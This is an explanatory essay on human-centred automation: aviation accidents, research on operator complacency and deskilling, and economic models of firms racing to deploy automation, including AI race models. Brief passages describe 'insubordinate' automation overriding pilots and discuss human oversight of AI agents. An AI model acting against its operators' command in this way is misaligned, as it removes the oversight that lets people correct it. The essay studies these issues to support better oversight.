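# Human-centred automation under competition: can people stay informed and in control when firms race to deploy?

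## What does human-centred automation ask for?

Human-centred automation is a principle for designing machines that take over part of a person's work. The person responsible for the result should stay in command of the machine, take a real part in the task, know what the machine is doing, and be able to predict and check its behaviour. Engineers developed the idea in aviation and manufacturing, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. It applies to anyone who supervises an automated system while it runs, usually called the operator. The operator might be an airline pilot, the driver of a partly automated car, or a programmer using an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with limited human input.

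Following the principle takes time and money. Designers have to test a new system with many kinds of users, and the users have to train on it. A firm that skips some of this work can sell sooner, so it is unclear whether competing firms can follow the principle at all.

### Why NASA wanted a philosophy of automation

The best-known statement of the principle is *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), by Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center. Billings was responding to a 1989 complaint from the Air Transport Association, the trade body of the US airlines. For two decades the industry had thought it right to automate "as much as possible", expecting less work for pilots and more safety. The association granted that many of the benefits had arrived, but it no longer believed that the most automation was always the best. It also objected that nobody had a scientific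 basis for deciding which tasks should go to the pilot and which to the machine.

Billings worried about a new, less common class of accident, in which the trouble lay in the interaction between crew and automation. In some cases a warning device failed after crews had come to depend on it. In others the automation worked as designed, but in a mode that was wrong for the moment. Billings did not think that automation had made flying dangerous. US accident rates had stayed level or fallen as highly automated airliners came into service, and the Boeing 757 and 767 had suffered one fatal accident between them in about ten years. Devices that warn of rising ground had sharply cut the number of crashes in which a crew flew a sound aircraft into a hillside. But forecasters expected passenger numbers to grow by 75% by the end of the century, so a constant accident rate would have meant more crashes.

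### The axiom and its corollaries

Regulations make the pilot in command answerable for the safety of the flight, and automation can fail, often in ways that nobody foresaw. A pilot who must answer for the outcome and cope with the failures needs the authority to do so. Billings therefore took it as an axiom that the human operator must be in command. His example of a breach was a type of electronic engine controller that cut an engine back to idle when it detected overspeed, whether or not the other engines were running. The pilot could not lock the function out. Billings called this potentially insubordinate automation.

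The first of six corollaries is that the operator must be involved to command effectively, which means having an active role in the task. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising over the Pacific at 41,000 feet when one engine lost power. The autopilot compensated, without using the rudder, until it reached its limits, while the crew concentrated on the engine. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and dived, and the crew regained control only at 9,500 feet. Billings thought that the pilots had become too remote from the details of the flying.

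To be involved, an operator must also be informed. Rudisill's *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems* describes the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, in which the cockpit display showed "3.3". In one mode, that figure meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 1,000 feet per minute, but in the mode engaged it meant 3,300 feet per minute. Eighty-seven people died, and the manufacturer redesigned the panel.

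The operator must be able to monitor the automation, including whether it is working at all. In 1987, a Northwest Airlines crash in Detroit killed 154 people after the crew skipped the checklist that would have reminded them to extend the flaps. The takeoff warning system should have alerted them, but it was not working. Its silence did not reveal the failure, because a working system would also have been silent if nothing was wrong.

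Monitoring in turn depends on predictable machines, because a pilot spots a fault by comparing what the aircraft does with what it should do. Billings describes an autopilot function that levelled the aircraft at a chosen altitude. Some types of aircraft approached that altitude so quickly that pilots doubted the aircraft would level off. When they stepped in to slow the climb, they switched the function off, although it had been working properly. Billings concluded that automation has to look predictable as well as be predictable.

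The remaining two corollaries require people and automation to check each other. Automated systems must be able to monitor the operator, since people make mistakes too. Shortly after takeoff from Los Angeles in 1987, a Delta captain reaching for the engine-controller switches shut off the fuel to both engines instead. The crew restarted them within a minute. Billings suggested that software should query such an action before carrying it out. Finally, each element of the system must have knowledge of the others' intent. At Nagoya in 1994, an Airbus crew trying to land accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots pushed the nose down while the automation trimmed it up. The crew may have believed they had disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed.

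Billings drew these principles from accident and incident reports and from 35 years of work with pilots and manufacturers, so they are expert judgement, and he said that many details were arguable. Accident files are also biased, because they include flights on which supervision failed but omit those on which automation saved a careless crew.

Billings added ten attributes to the principles, most of which are in tension with one another. Automation should be accountable (able to explain its actions on request) but subordinate, predictable but adaptable, comprehensible but flexible, and dependable but informative. A system that adjusts itself to more circumstances becomes harder to predict, and one that offers more options becomes harder to understand. Only the last two attributes are easy to combine: error-resistant systems make mistakes difficult to commit, and error-tolerant ones limit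 the damage when mistakes happen. Where designers had to compromise, Billings wanted them to err on the side of keeping the operator in the loop. Only a trial of the whole system with pilots of differing skill could prove that a compromise was good. Such trials were costly and often came late, "under extreme pressure to certificate and deliver a new aircraft".

Five years later, in *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*, Billings (1996) related the incidents to four properties of the machines: complexity, autonomy, coupling between parts, and opacity, meaning too little feedback to operators. The principle also reached official guidance. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, tells designers to automate where it supports the user and never simply because the technology is available.

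### When there is no operator left

Billings wrote in the 1991 guidelines that a fully autonomous system is by definition not human-centred, because no person has a critical role in it once it has been designed. This matters for competition because a firm can abandon the principle in two ways. It can keep the operator but supply poor displays, confusing modes and too little training, or it can do without the operator, in which case guidelines on displays no longer apply.

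Billings accepted automation that reduced the crew, but not automation that removed the last person in charge. Better radios had already made the radio operator unnecessary, navigation systems had replaced the navigator, and further automation had reduced the crew from three to two. He counted all this as a success because the people who remained could still run the flight.

Billings argued for keeping that person because weather and equipment produce situations that no designer has foreseen. In 1977 a Delta crew found one of their elevators, the surfaces that pitch the aircraft, jammed fully up after takeoff. No standard procedure helped, but they worked out how to steer with engine power alone and landed safely. Billings added that nobody had built a computer able to cope with such variety in real time. That point concerns the computers of 1991 and weakens as machines improve. His argument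 from responsibility, that pilots must have command if they are to answer for safety, depends less on the state of the technology. But it no longer applies if a company moves the responsibility elsewhere, and whether people are then less safe is an empirical question.

### Levels of automation

Most systems fall between manual and autonomous. Engineers describe them by their level of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does. A widely used scale, which goes back to Thomas Sheridan's work in the 1970s, has ten levels.

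| Level | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own program calls for it |
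| 10 | Selects and acts alone, disregarding the person |

A single number can't adequately describe the automation of a system that gathers much of the information but takes none of the action. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. The ground-warning devices of Billings's day were highly automated in the first two functions but left the climb to the pilot. Under this model, designers should first choose levels by their effects on people's mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next), complacency (checking less because the system has usually worked) and skill. They should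 then consider reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

Billings had already considered the difference between levels 5 and 6, which he called management by consent and management by exception. Management by consent keeps the operator more involved, provided the operator thinks before consenting. He conceded that nobody yet knew how to stop operators from consenting without much thought.

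Researchers dispute how well such schemes predict behaviour. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique by the engineer David Kaber, agree with him that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that predictions have not matched real-life observations. The levels are still useful for saying what a machine is permitted to do, but they are a weaker guide to how its supervisor will perform.

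### The factory tradition

A separate school of human-centred design, focused on work, grew up in British engineering. Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer in Manchester, had developed software to help people design control systems. Mike Cooley, also an engineer, wrote about computer-aided design from a trade-union viewpoint. In *Human Centred Systems*, Cooley (1987) argued that designers treat human judgement as a source of uncertainty and try to remove it, although people's ability to handle uncertainty helps keep a system robust. The result is deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the task. One of his cases was a program that only let architects arrange ready-made building elements. Architects who had used such systems for two or three years found that other employers regarded them as deskilled.

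Cooley reports that Rosenbrock saw two paths for computer-aided design. Engineers could accept the designer's skill and build better tools for exercising it, or they could break the work into a sequence of simple choices that someone with less training could make. Rosenbrock's software took the first path. It displayed how stable and responsive a control system would be, and left the designer to judge what to change. European research money later paid for factory trials of the approach, including a group of lathes at Rolls-Royce, which CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, contrasts with "total automation".

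The two traditions overlap, and Billings cites Cooley on deskilling, but the two men would judge some machines differently. An automated line with a vigilant, well-informed supervisor and an effective stop button could satisfy much of what Billings asks for, but Cooley would object to it if the supervisor had once been a craftsman. They also place the blame differently. Cooley attributed large corporations' lack of enthusiasm for skill-based machine tools to politics, and wrote of a "relentless drive to control and exploit all who work". If he is right, some of what looks like the effect of rivalry between firms comes from a struggle between managers and workers inside them.

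### Three claims about competition

People have suspected that competition harms automation design for about as long as the field has existed. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reports that a 1976 study of airliner automation by E. Edwards listed "pressure of commercial competition" among six problems. In 1980 Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry, whom Billings quotes at length, warned that automation was advancing faster than anyone could understand its effects on crews, though they thought it unrealistic to call for a halt. These observers were well placed, but they were giving opinions, and none of them measured the effect of competition. Billings judged that technology had largely driven the evolution of cockpit automation, which could happen even in an industry with a single manufacturer.

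The suspicion also bundles together three claims that need different evidence.

**Competition makes firms deploy too early.** The design may be sound, or would be after another year's work, but the firm cuts trials and training short because it fears a rival. Evidence of this would be a launch date brought forward because of a competitor, and faults that more testing would have exposed. If this is the main problem, anything that gives firms more time should help.

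**Competition makes firms design human control badly.** Airlines can compare prices and fuel consumption before they buy, but it is harder for them to judge how well a display will serve a tired pilot on a bad night. A manufacturer therefore has reason to spend money elsewhere, and delaying the launch would not change that. The Strasbourg display had a fault of this kind. But a monopolist could have built the same display, so a bad design is evidence of the effect of competition only where there is some sign that competition made it more likely.

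**Competition makes firms remove human control altogether.** Firms have to pay operators, and a machine that waits for approval can work only as fast as the person approving its actions. The relevant facts are how many machines one person watches, whether people approve actions before or after they happen, and who can stop the system. Removing human control doesn't by itself prove harm, since some tasks may go better with nobody supervising.

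The claims can also reinforce one another. A firm that gives its operators poor displays will get poor supervision, and can then cite it as a reason to do without operators.

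## Why is it hard for people to supervise automation?

An operator who supervises an automated system has to notice when it goes wrong, and then either take over or call somebody who can. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that supervising can be harder than doing the whole task by hand, and that better automation can make it harder still. Much of the later research tests some part of that argument.

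### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, where a few people in a control room run a large installation. Designers who saw operators as unreliable and inefficient automated as much as they could, but they could automate only the tasks they knew how to specify. This left operators with the hard parts of the job. For example, a computer might handle normal running and shutdown, while people handled start-up and anything abnormal.

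The operator then gets worse at the hard parts because they get less practice. Experienced operators bring a process to a new setting in a few smooth moves, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct, so the output swings above and below the target. Physical skills decay without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent a long time watching a machine may now be inexperienced. That person will have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

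Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

Even a skilled operator needs time to understand what a process is doing before taking control of it. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been watching lacks this understanding and has no time to develop it in an emergency. Researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the difficulty of taking over after a period of watching.

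Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Before the Detroit air crash of 1987, nobody noticed that an alarm had failed. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

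An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it can correct no further, as the autopilot did on the China Airlines 747 over the Pacific. Companies often install a computer because it decides faster than a person or takes more into account. The operator cannot check each of its decisions in real time, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that a company that installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough has given the human monitor an impossible task.

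The last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in and so miss the practice that staff get at a plant with frequent alarms.

Bainbridge's paper is a five-page argument based on other people's studies, with no new experiment. According to the paper, the problem goes away when a plant is simple and cheap to shut down, because the automation can shut it down without anyone having to take over in a hurry. An aircraft can't be shut down in flight.

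### Relying on a machine that usually works

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested the point about monitoring in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They asked 40 people in a simple flight simulation to follow a target by hand, manage the fuel, and monitor an automated routine for detecting malfunctions, all at the same time. The routine missed some malfunctions. For some participants it detected a constant share, either high or low, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. Each person completed four 30-minute sessions.

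Parasuraman and colleagues found that after about 20 minutes, people monitoring automation with constant reliability were much worse at catching what it missed than people monitoring automation whose reliability kept changing. They presented the result as the first empirical evidence of how automation complacency affects performance.

The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task. People caught failures very efficiently, regardless of how the routine behaved. This suggests that participants with several tasks were not simply lazy, but were attending to the ones no machine was doing, which is sensible most of the time. An employer could give supervisors nothing else to do, but would then lose much of the labour that the automation was meant to save. This also might not work over a whole shift, because the sessions were no longer than the half-hour for which people can stay vigilant.

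Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied a related problem with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. Researchers call the wrongly followed advice an error of commission and the missed event an error of omission. The group's best-known experiment, published in 1999, also appears in Skitka's NASA report, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*

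Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. This half knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid did not announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction at six others.

| Average result per person | With the aid | Without the aid |
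| --- | --- | --- |
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Does not apply |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen. They underestimated how reliable the aid was, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds. Telling operators that a system is fallible may not help much, since these students already believed it.

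Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) said the gap between the two groups should raise serious concern about modern cockpit design. But the group with the aid scored about five points higher overall. The aid improved performance on most events and worsened it on the few where the aid failed.

Even when people notice that automation has failed, they can struggle to take over. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules) to help with it, which then failed. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure, and their level of awareness depended largely on how much control they had kept beforehand. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working things out to passively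 receiving answers. That change can happen within a single session, before skills have had time to fade.

### Better routine performance and worse failures

Researchers call the combined pattern the lumberjack effect, from the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which they describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the machine did more of a given stage of the task or took on later stages, such as choosing what to do.

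The original experiments rarely reported the size of their effects, so the analysts used rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. More automation went with better routine performance (+0.51 across 16 experiments) but worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34 across nine). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased, though two of the eleven experiments that measured it found the opposite.

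The trade-off looked worst where the machine went from analysing information to selecting the action. Across that boundary, the correlation between the level of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but this figure comes from only two experiments. The analysts found no medium level of automation that avoided the trade-off, but they recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern.

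This creates a commercial problem, because buyers see the routine gain every day but rarely see the loss. If a system fails in one case out of 10,000, a hospital that tries it on 1,000 cases has about a 10% chance of seeing even one failure. The hospital would need about 300,000 cases to see 30 failures, which would allow only a rough judgement of how well its staff recover. A supplier can demonstrate the benefit of automating one more step in an afternoon, but it can demonstrate almost no benefit from spending the same money on helping people recover. That is a reason to expect firms to underinvest in human control even when nobody is rushing to launch.

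The buyer may still be right to buy the system. If it fails with probability *p*, gains *g* on each ordinary case and loses an extra *l* on each failure, it does more good than harm as long as *l* is less than *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*. With one failure in 10,000, the extra loss has to be nearly 10,000 times the ordinary gain before the automation does net harm. A crash can cause a loss that large, but a mis-sorted parcel never will. Buyers can measure *g* fairly well, but their estimates of *p* and *l* are mostly guesses.

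### Do trained staff behave the same way?

Fourteen of those 18 experiments used students, and only three used people who were expert at the task. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who doubt that levels of automation predict much in complex work, therefore studied professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they report an experiment in which licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a power plant. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

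Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The automation, a computerised system that guided crews through procedures, never failed. A valve in the plant failed instead, and one would expect a working support system to help with that. The measure of situation awareness recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew what the readings were. With only eight crews in each condition, the study could have missed a real effect. And the operators' own ratings did suggest out-of-the-loop problems.

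The first objection seems to settle the narrow question, since an experiment in which the automation keeps working can't show how people cope when it stops. But it doesn't show that the general claim holds. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis included few real operators, and that whether the trade-off holds in complex real work is still open. Research on partly automated cars is also unsettled. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some studies found automation worsened drivers' workload, while others found it much the same as in manual driving.

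Laboratory results could make human supervision look either worse or better than it is. Professionals have training, colleagues, checklists and a licence to lose, and students taking part for course credit have none of these. That would make real supervision better than the experiments suggest. But Skitka's students met 12 failures in little more than an hour, while a professional may go years without meeting one, and a short experiment can't reproduce how that affects attention. Experience doesn't seem to eliminate the problem, since Skitka also reports automation bias in a parallel simulation with two-pilot crews.

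Short experiments are least informative about deskilling, because skills take longer than a single session to fade. The most discussed recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. The system marks possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the system, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They counted how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

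The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. If the AI caused the drop, these experts became worse at a life-saving task within a few months.

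This observational study cannot show that using the AI eroded the doctors' skill, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. Anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways that nobody recorded. With the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had managed alone before it was introduced. Lost skill can't easily explain that unless the AI helped very little. Deskilling could plausibly explain the figures, but so could a change in workload or patients. A stronger study would introduce the AI at randomly chosen centres and follow the doctors for years.

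### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to tell people to check the automation. Skitka tried several ways of doing this with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Some were told in training that they must verify, and others also learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. The on-screen prompt made no measurable difference, and neither did training that only told people to verify. Adding a second person didn't help either, although that person had to do arithmetic problems as well as monitor. Only the lesson about errors helped, cutting the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, though it made training slightly longer. But it did nothing for events that the aid failed to announce, and people who had taken it still followed more than four in ten of the wrong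 instructions.

Designers can show how certain the machine is, so that people know what to check. This saves time when its high-confidence decisions are correct. But in an experiment reported in *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* (1994), people examined less information when the machine displayed high confidence, and were more likely to accept its wrong decisions. Showing confidence can therefore make high-confidence errors harder to catch, so it is worth doing only if the machine's confidence closely tracks its accuracy. Somebody has to pay for the testing to establish this.

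Showing people what the automation is doing has also had mixed results. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that it helped people supervising the automation of single components. In a third experiment, the benefit did not appear with automation that carried out procedures by itself. AI agents are closer to this kind of automation than to the automation of single components.

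Another approach is to make failures more frequent. The experiment with variable reliability suggests that people keep checking a machine that has recently failed. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. In a study that Bainbridge cites, performance was worse with computer help because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's.

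Trainers can encourage people to check automation by exposing them to its failures during training. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some participants experience rare failures of a diagnostic aid while learning to use it. Those participants later checked the aid more thoroughly, though still less than they should have. The method takes training time but doesn't reduce daily output, which makes it one of the better options. A short experiment can't show how often staff would need to repeat the training.

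Practice without the automation is a more direct remedy for lost skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator training if managers dismissed that idea. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but training fast and accurate reactions requires an expensive one, and no simulator can reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Hands-on practice reduces output, because the automation usually does the job better. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

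It is unclear how much practice would be enough to prevent deskilling. After they began using the AI, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it. If their results do show deskilling, working unaided almost half the time did not prevent it.

Adaptive automation is a more elaborate version, in which tasks pass between person and machine as conditions change. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues) describes it as a way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing the drawbacks. But people need time to switch from watching to controlling, even when they choose the moment themselves, and they must always know which tasks the computer has.

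The operator can also decide first and see the machine's answer afterwards. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think, with 199 participants who chose healthier ingredients for meals. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than ordinary explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A firm that makes operators decide first gives its customers a product they like less and loses most of the saving in labour, because a person still does the whole task.

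Any remedy that relies on people checking an automated system's work must give them enough time to check it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of experts in computer science and psychology to check an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer where they expected the AI to be weak. These were design workshops, so they are evidence of how the work felt, not of how many errors got through. Programmers who approve an AI agent's commands one at a time similarly have many items to check and little time for each.

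An employer can slow the machine to a speed that people can follow. Bainbridge thought this necessary wherever an operator has to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, even if it made the computer less efficient. The employer can instead keep it at full speed and leave the supervisor too little time to check its decisions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that such oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to prevent it.

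## Why would competing firms release automation before people can supervise it well?

Most measures that help people supervise automation require more training or labour, or reduce sales, and some delay the launch. A firm may skip them to gain a first-mover advantage, the lasting benefit of reaching the market before its rivals. An early firm can sign up customers who later find it hard to switch. A firm may also skip them because much of the harm from poor supervision falls on others, such as passengers, patients and operators. Economists call this an externality. A firm that doesn't pay for the harm has less reason to prevent it, whether or not it has a rival.

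### A worked example

Suppose two firms sell similar automated systems in a market worth 100. Each firm can either take care, by testing the system with operators and training them, or rush. If both make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one rushes, it gets 70 and its rival gets 30. Taking care costs 5. A firm that rushes causes expected harm of 30. It bears a share *s* of that harm, through things such as lawsuits and recalls, and outsiders bear the rest. These numbers are made up to illustrate how the two motives interact.

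| One firm's profit | Rival takes care | Rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It takes care | 45 | 25 |
| It rushes | 70 − 30*s* | 50 − 30*s* |

If the rival takes care, a firm earns 45 by taking care and 70 − 30*s* by rushing. If the rival rushes, the firm earns 25 by taking care and 50 − 30*s* by rushing. In both cases, rushing earns more if 30*s* < 25, which means *s* is below about 0.83. But if *s* is above 5/30, or about 0.17, each firm earns more when both take care (45) than when both rush (50 − 30*s*).

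When *s* is between 0.17 and 0.83, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each makes the choice that is best for itself and both end up worse off. At *s* = 0.5, for example, both rush and earn 35 each, when they could have earned 45. Below 0.17, both firms gain from rushing and only outsiders lose, so the firms face no dilemma. At *s* = 0.1, each firm earns 47 instead of 45, while outsiders suffer harm of 54.

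A single company that owned both businesses would have no rival's customers to win, so it would take care whenever *s* was above 0.17. Competition therefore changes the outcome only when *s* is between the two thresholds. Below 0.17, a monopolist would rush too, and competing firms given more time wouldn't use it to take care.

More generally, suppose that a firm that rushes alone takes sales of *a* from its rival, that careful design costs *c* and brings in extra sales of *v*, and that rushing causes harm of *h*. A firm gains by rushing if *s* is below (*a* + *c* − *v*)/*h*, and both firms are better off if both take care than if both rush when *s* is above (*c* − *v*)/*h*.

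| Case | Rushing pays if *s* is below | Both prefer joint care if *s* is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original numbers | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Lone rusher gets 60 instead of 70 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Careful design earns 10 in extra sales | 0.5 | Always |

In the last case the extra sales come from new customers, so careful design costs 5 and earns 10. Firms that bear less than half of the harm would still rush, because taking 20 from a rival is worth more. Evidence that careful design is profitable therefore doesn't prove that competing firms will choose it.

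### Racing to be first

Real firms also choose when to launch, and waiting has advantages. *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981) describes the basic trade-off in which a firm that waits to adopt a technology gives up some profit but may pay less for adoption. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) analyse what happens when each firm also fears that the other will adopt first.

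Suppose the best time to launch is month 24, but whichever firm launches first will earn more. If one firm plans to launch then, its rival does better to launch in month 23, which gives the first firm a reason to launch in month 22, and so on. This stops only at a date so early that launching first earns no more than launching second. Fudenberg and Tirole found that the threat of pre-emption equalises profits in this way when there are two firms, but not in general when there are more. They also found that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt late, which earns them more than any other outcome in which they profit equally.

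Their model covers the timing of adoption but not safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) connects the two for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In this model, a system is more likely to be safe the longer its developer spends on safety research, and one released with no testing is almost certain to be unsafe. A developer that releases a month earlier to beat a rival therefore has one month less for testing.

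Competition made people hurry in a laboratory experiment reported in *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008). The 72 participants could invest in a project whose value moved at random, tended to rise, and could vanish at any moment. They played some rounds alone and others in groups of three, in which the first to invest took the project and the others got nothing. In theory, someone who must pay 60 to invest should wait until the project is worth 90 or 108 when alone, depending on how its value moves, but should invest before it reaches 67 when there are two rivals. Participants did invest at much lower values when they had rivals.

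Anderson and colleagues also varied how the project's value moved over time, and so how much an investor could gain by waiting. This changed the decisions of people investing alone but had no significant effect on those with rivals. If firms behave similarly, a firm with rivals may not test for longer even when doing so would greatly improve the product. However, few real markets give the first firm everything, and nobody in the experiment had to choose between speed and safety.

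A lead can also reduce the pressure to rush. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a tiny head start can keep rivals out of a patent race, unless a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. A leader whose rivals have given up can take its time. We should therefore expect firms to rush most where a follower can still overtake the leader.

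### Does the number of rivals matter?

The best-known model of a race that sacrifices safety comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *q* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability *q* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

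Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *qe*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, in which case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *qe*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses safety *q* = *µ*/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

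With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If every team knows every other team's capability, the probabilities rise to 67% and 83%. In that case, the leading team cuts safety just enough to stay ahead of the second, so the danger is greater when the race is close.

Adding rivals can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the formulas give a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for a real industry, so the model is useful for identifying what could raise or lower the risk, but not for estimating how large it is.

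Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed. With enough firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

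Less extreme accidents can have a similar effect. Suppose that in the worked example, 10% of the harm from one firm's rushing falls on the other because the public loses trust in the whole industry. A firm ignores its rival's loss when deciding whether to rush, so the upper threshold stays at 0.83. But both firms now lose more when both rush, so the lower threshold falls from 0.17 to 0.07. Shared damage therefore makes firms want joint restraint, but it doesn't give either firm a reason to hold back first.

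### When can rivals hold each other back?

Two firms that compete for years can respond to each other's choices. At *s* = 0.5, a firm that rushes while its rival takes care earns 55 instead of 45. If the rival then rushes in every later round, both earn 35, so the first firm gains 10 once and loses 10 in each later round. A firm that gives enough weight to future earnings will therefore keep taking care as long as its rival does.

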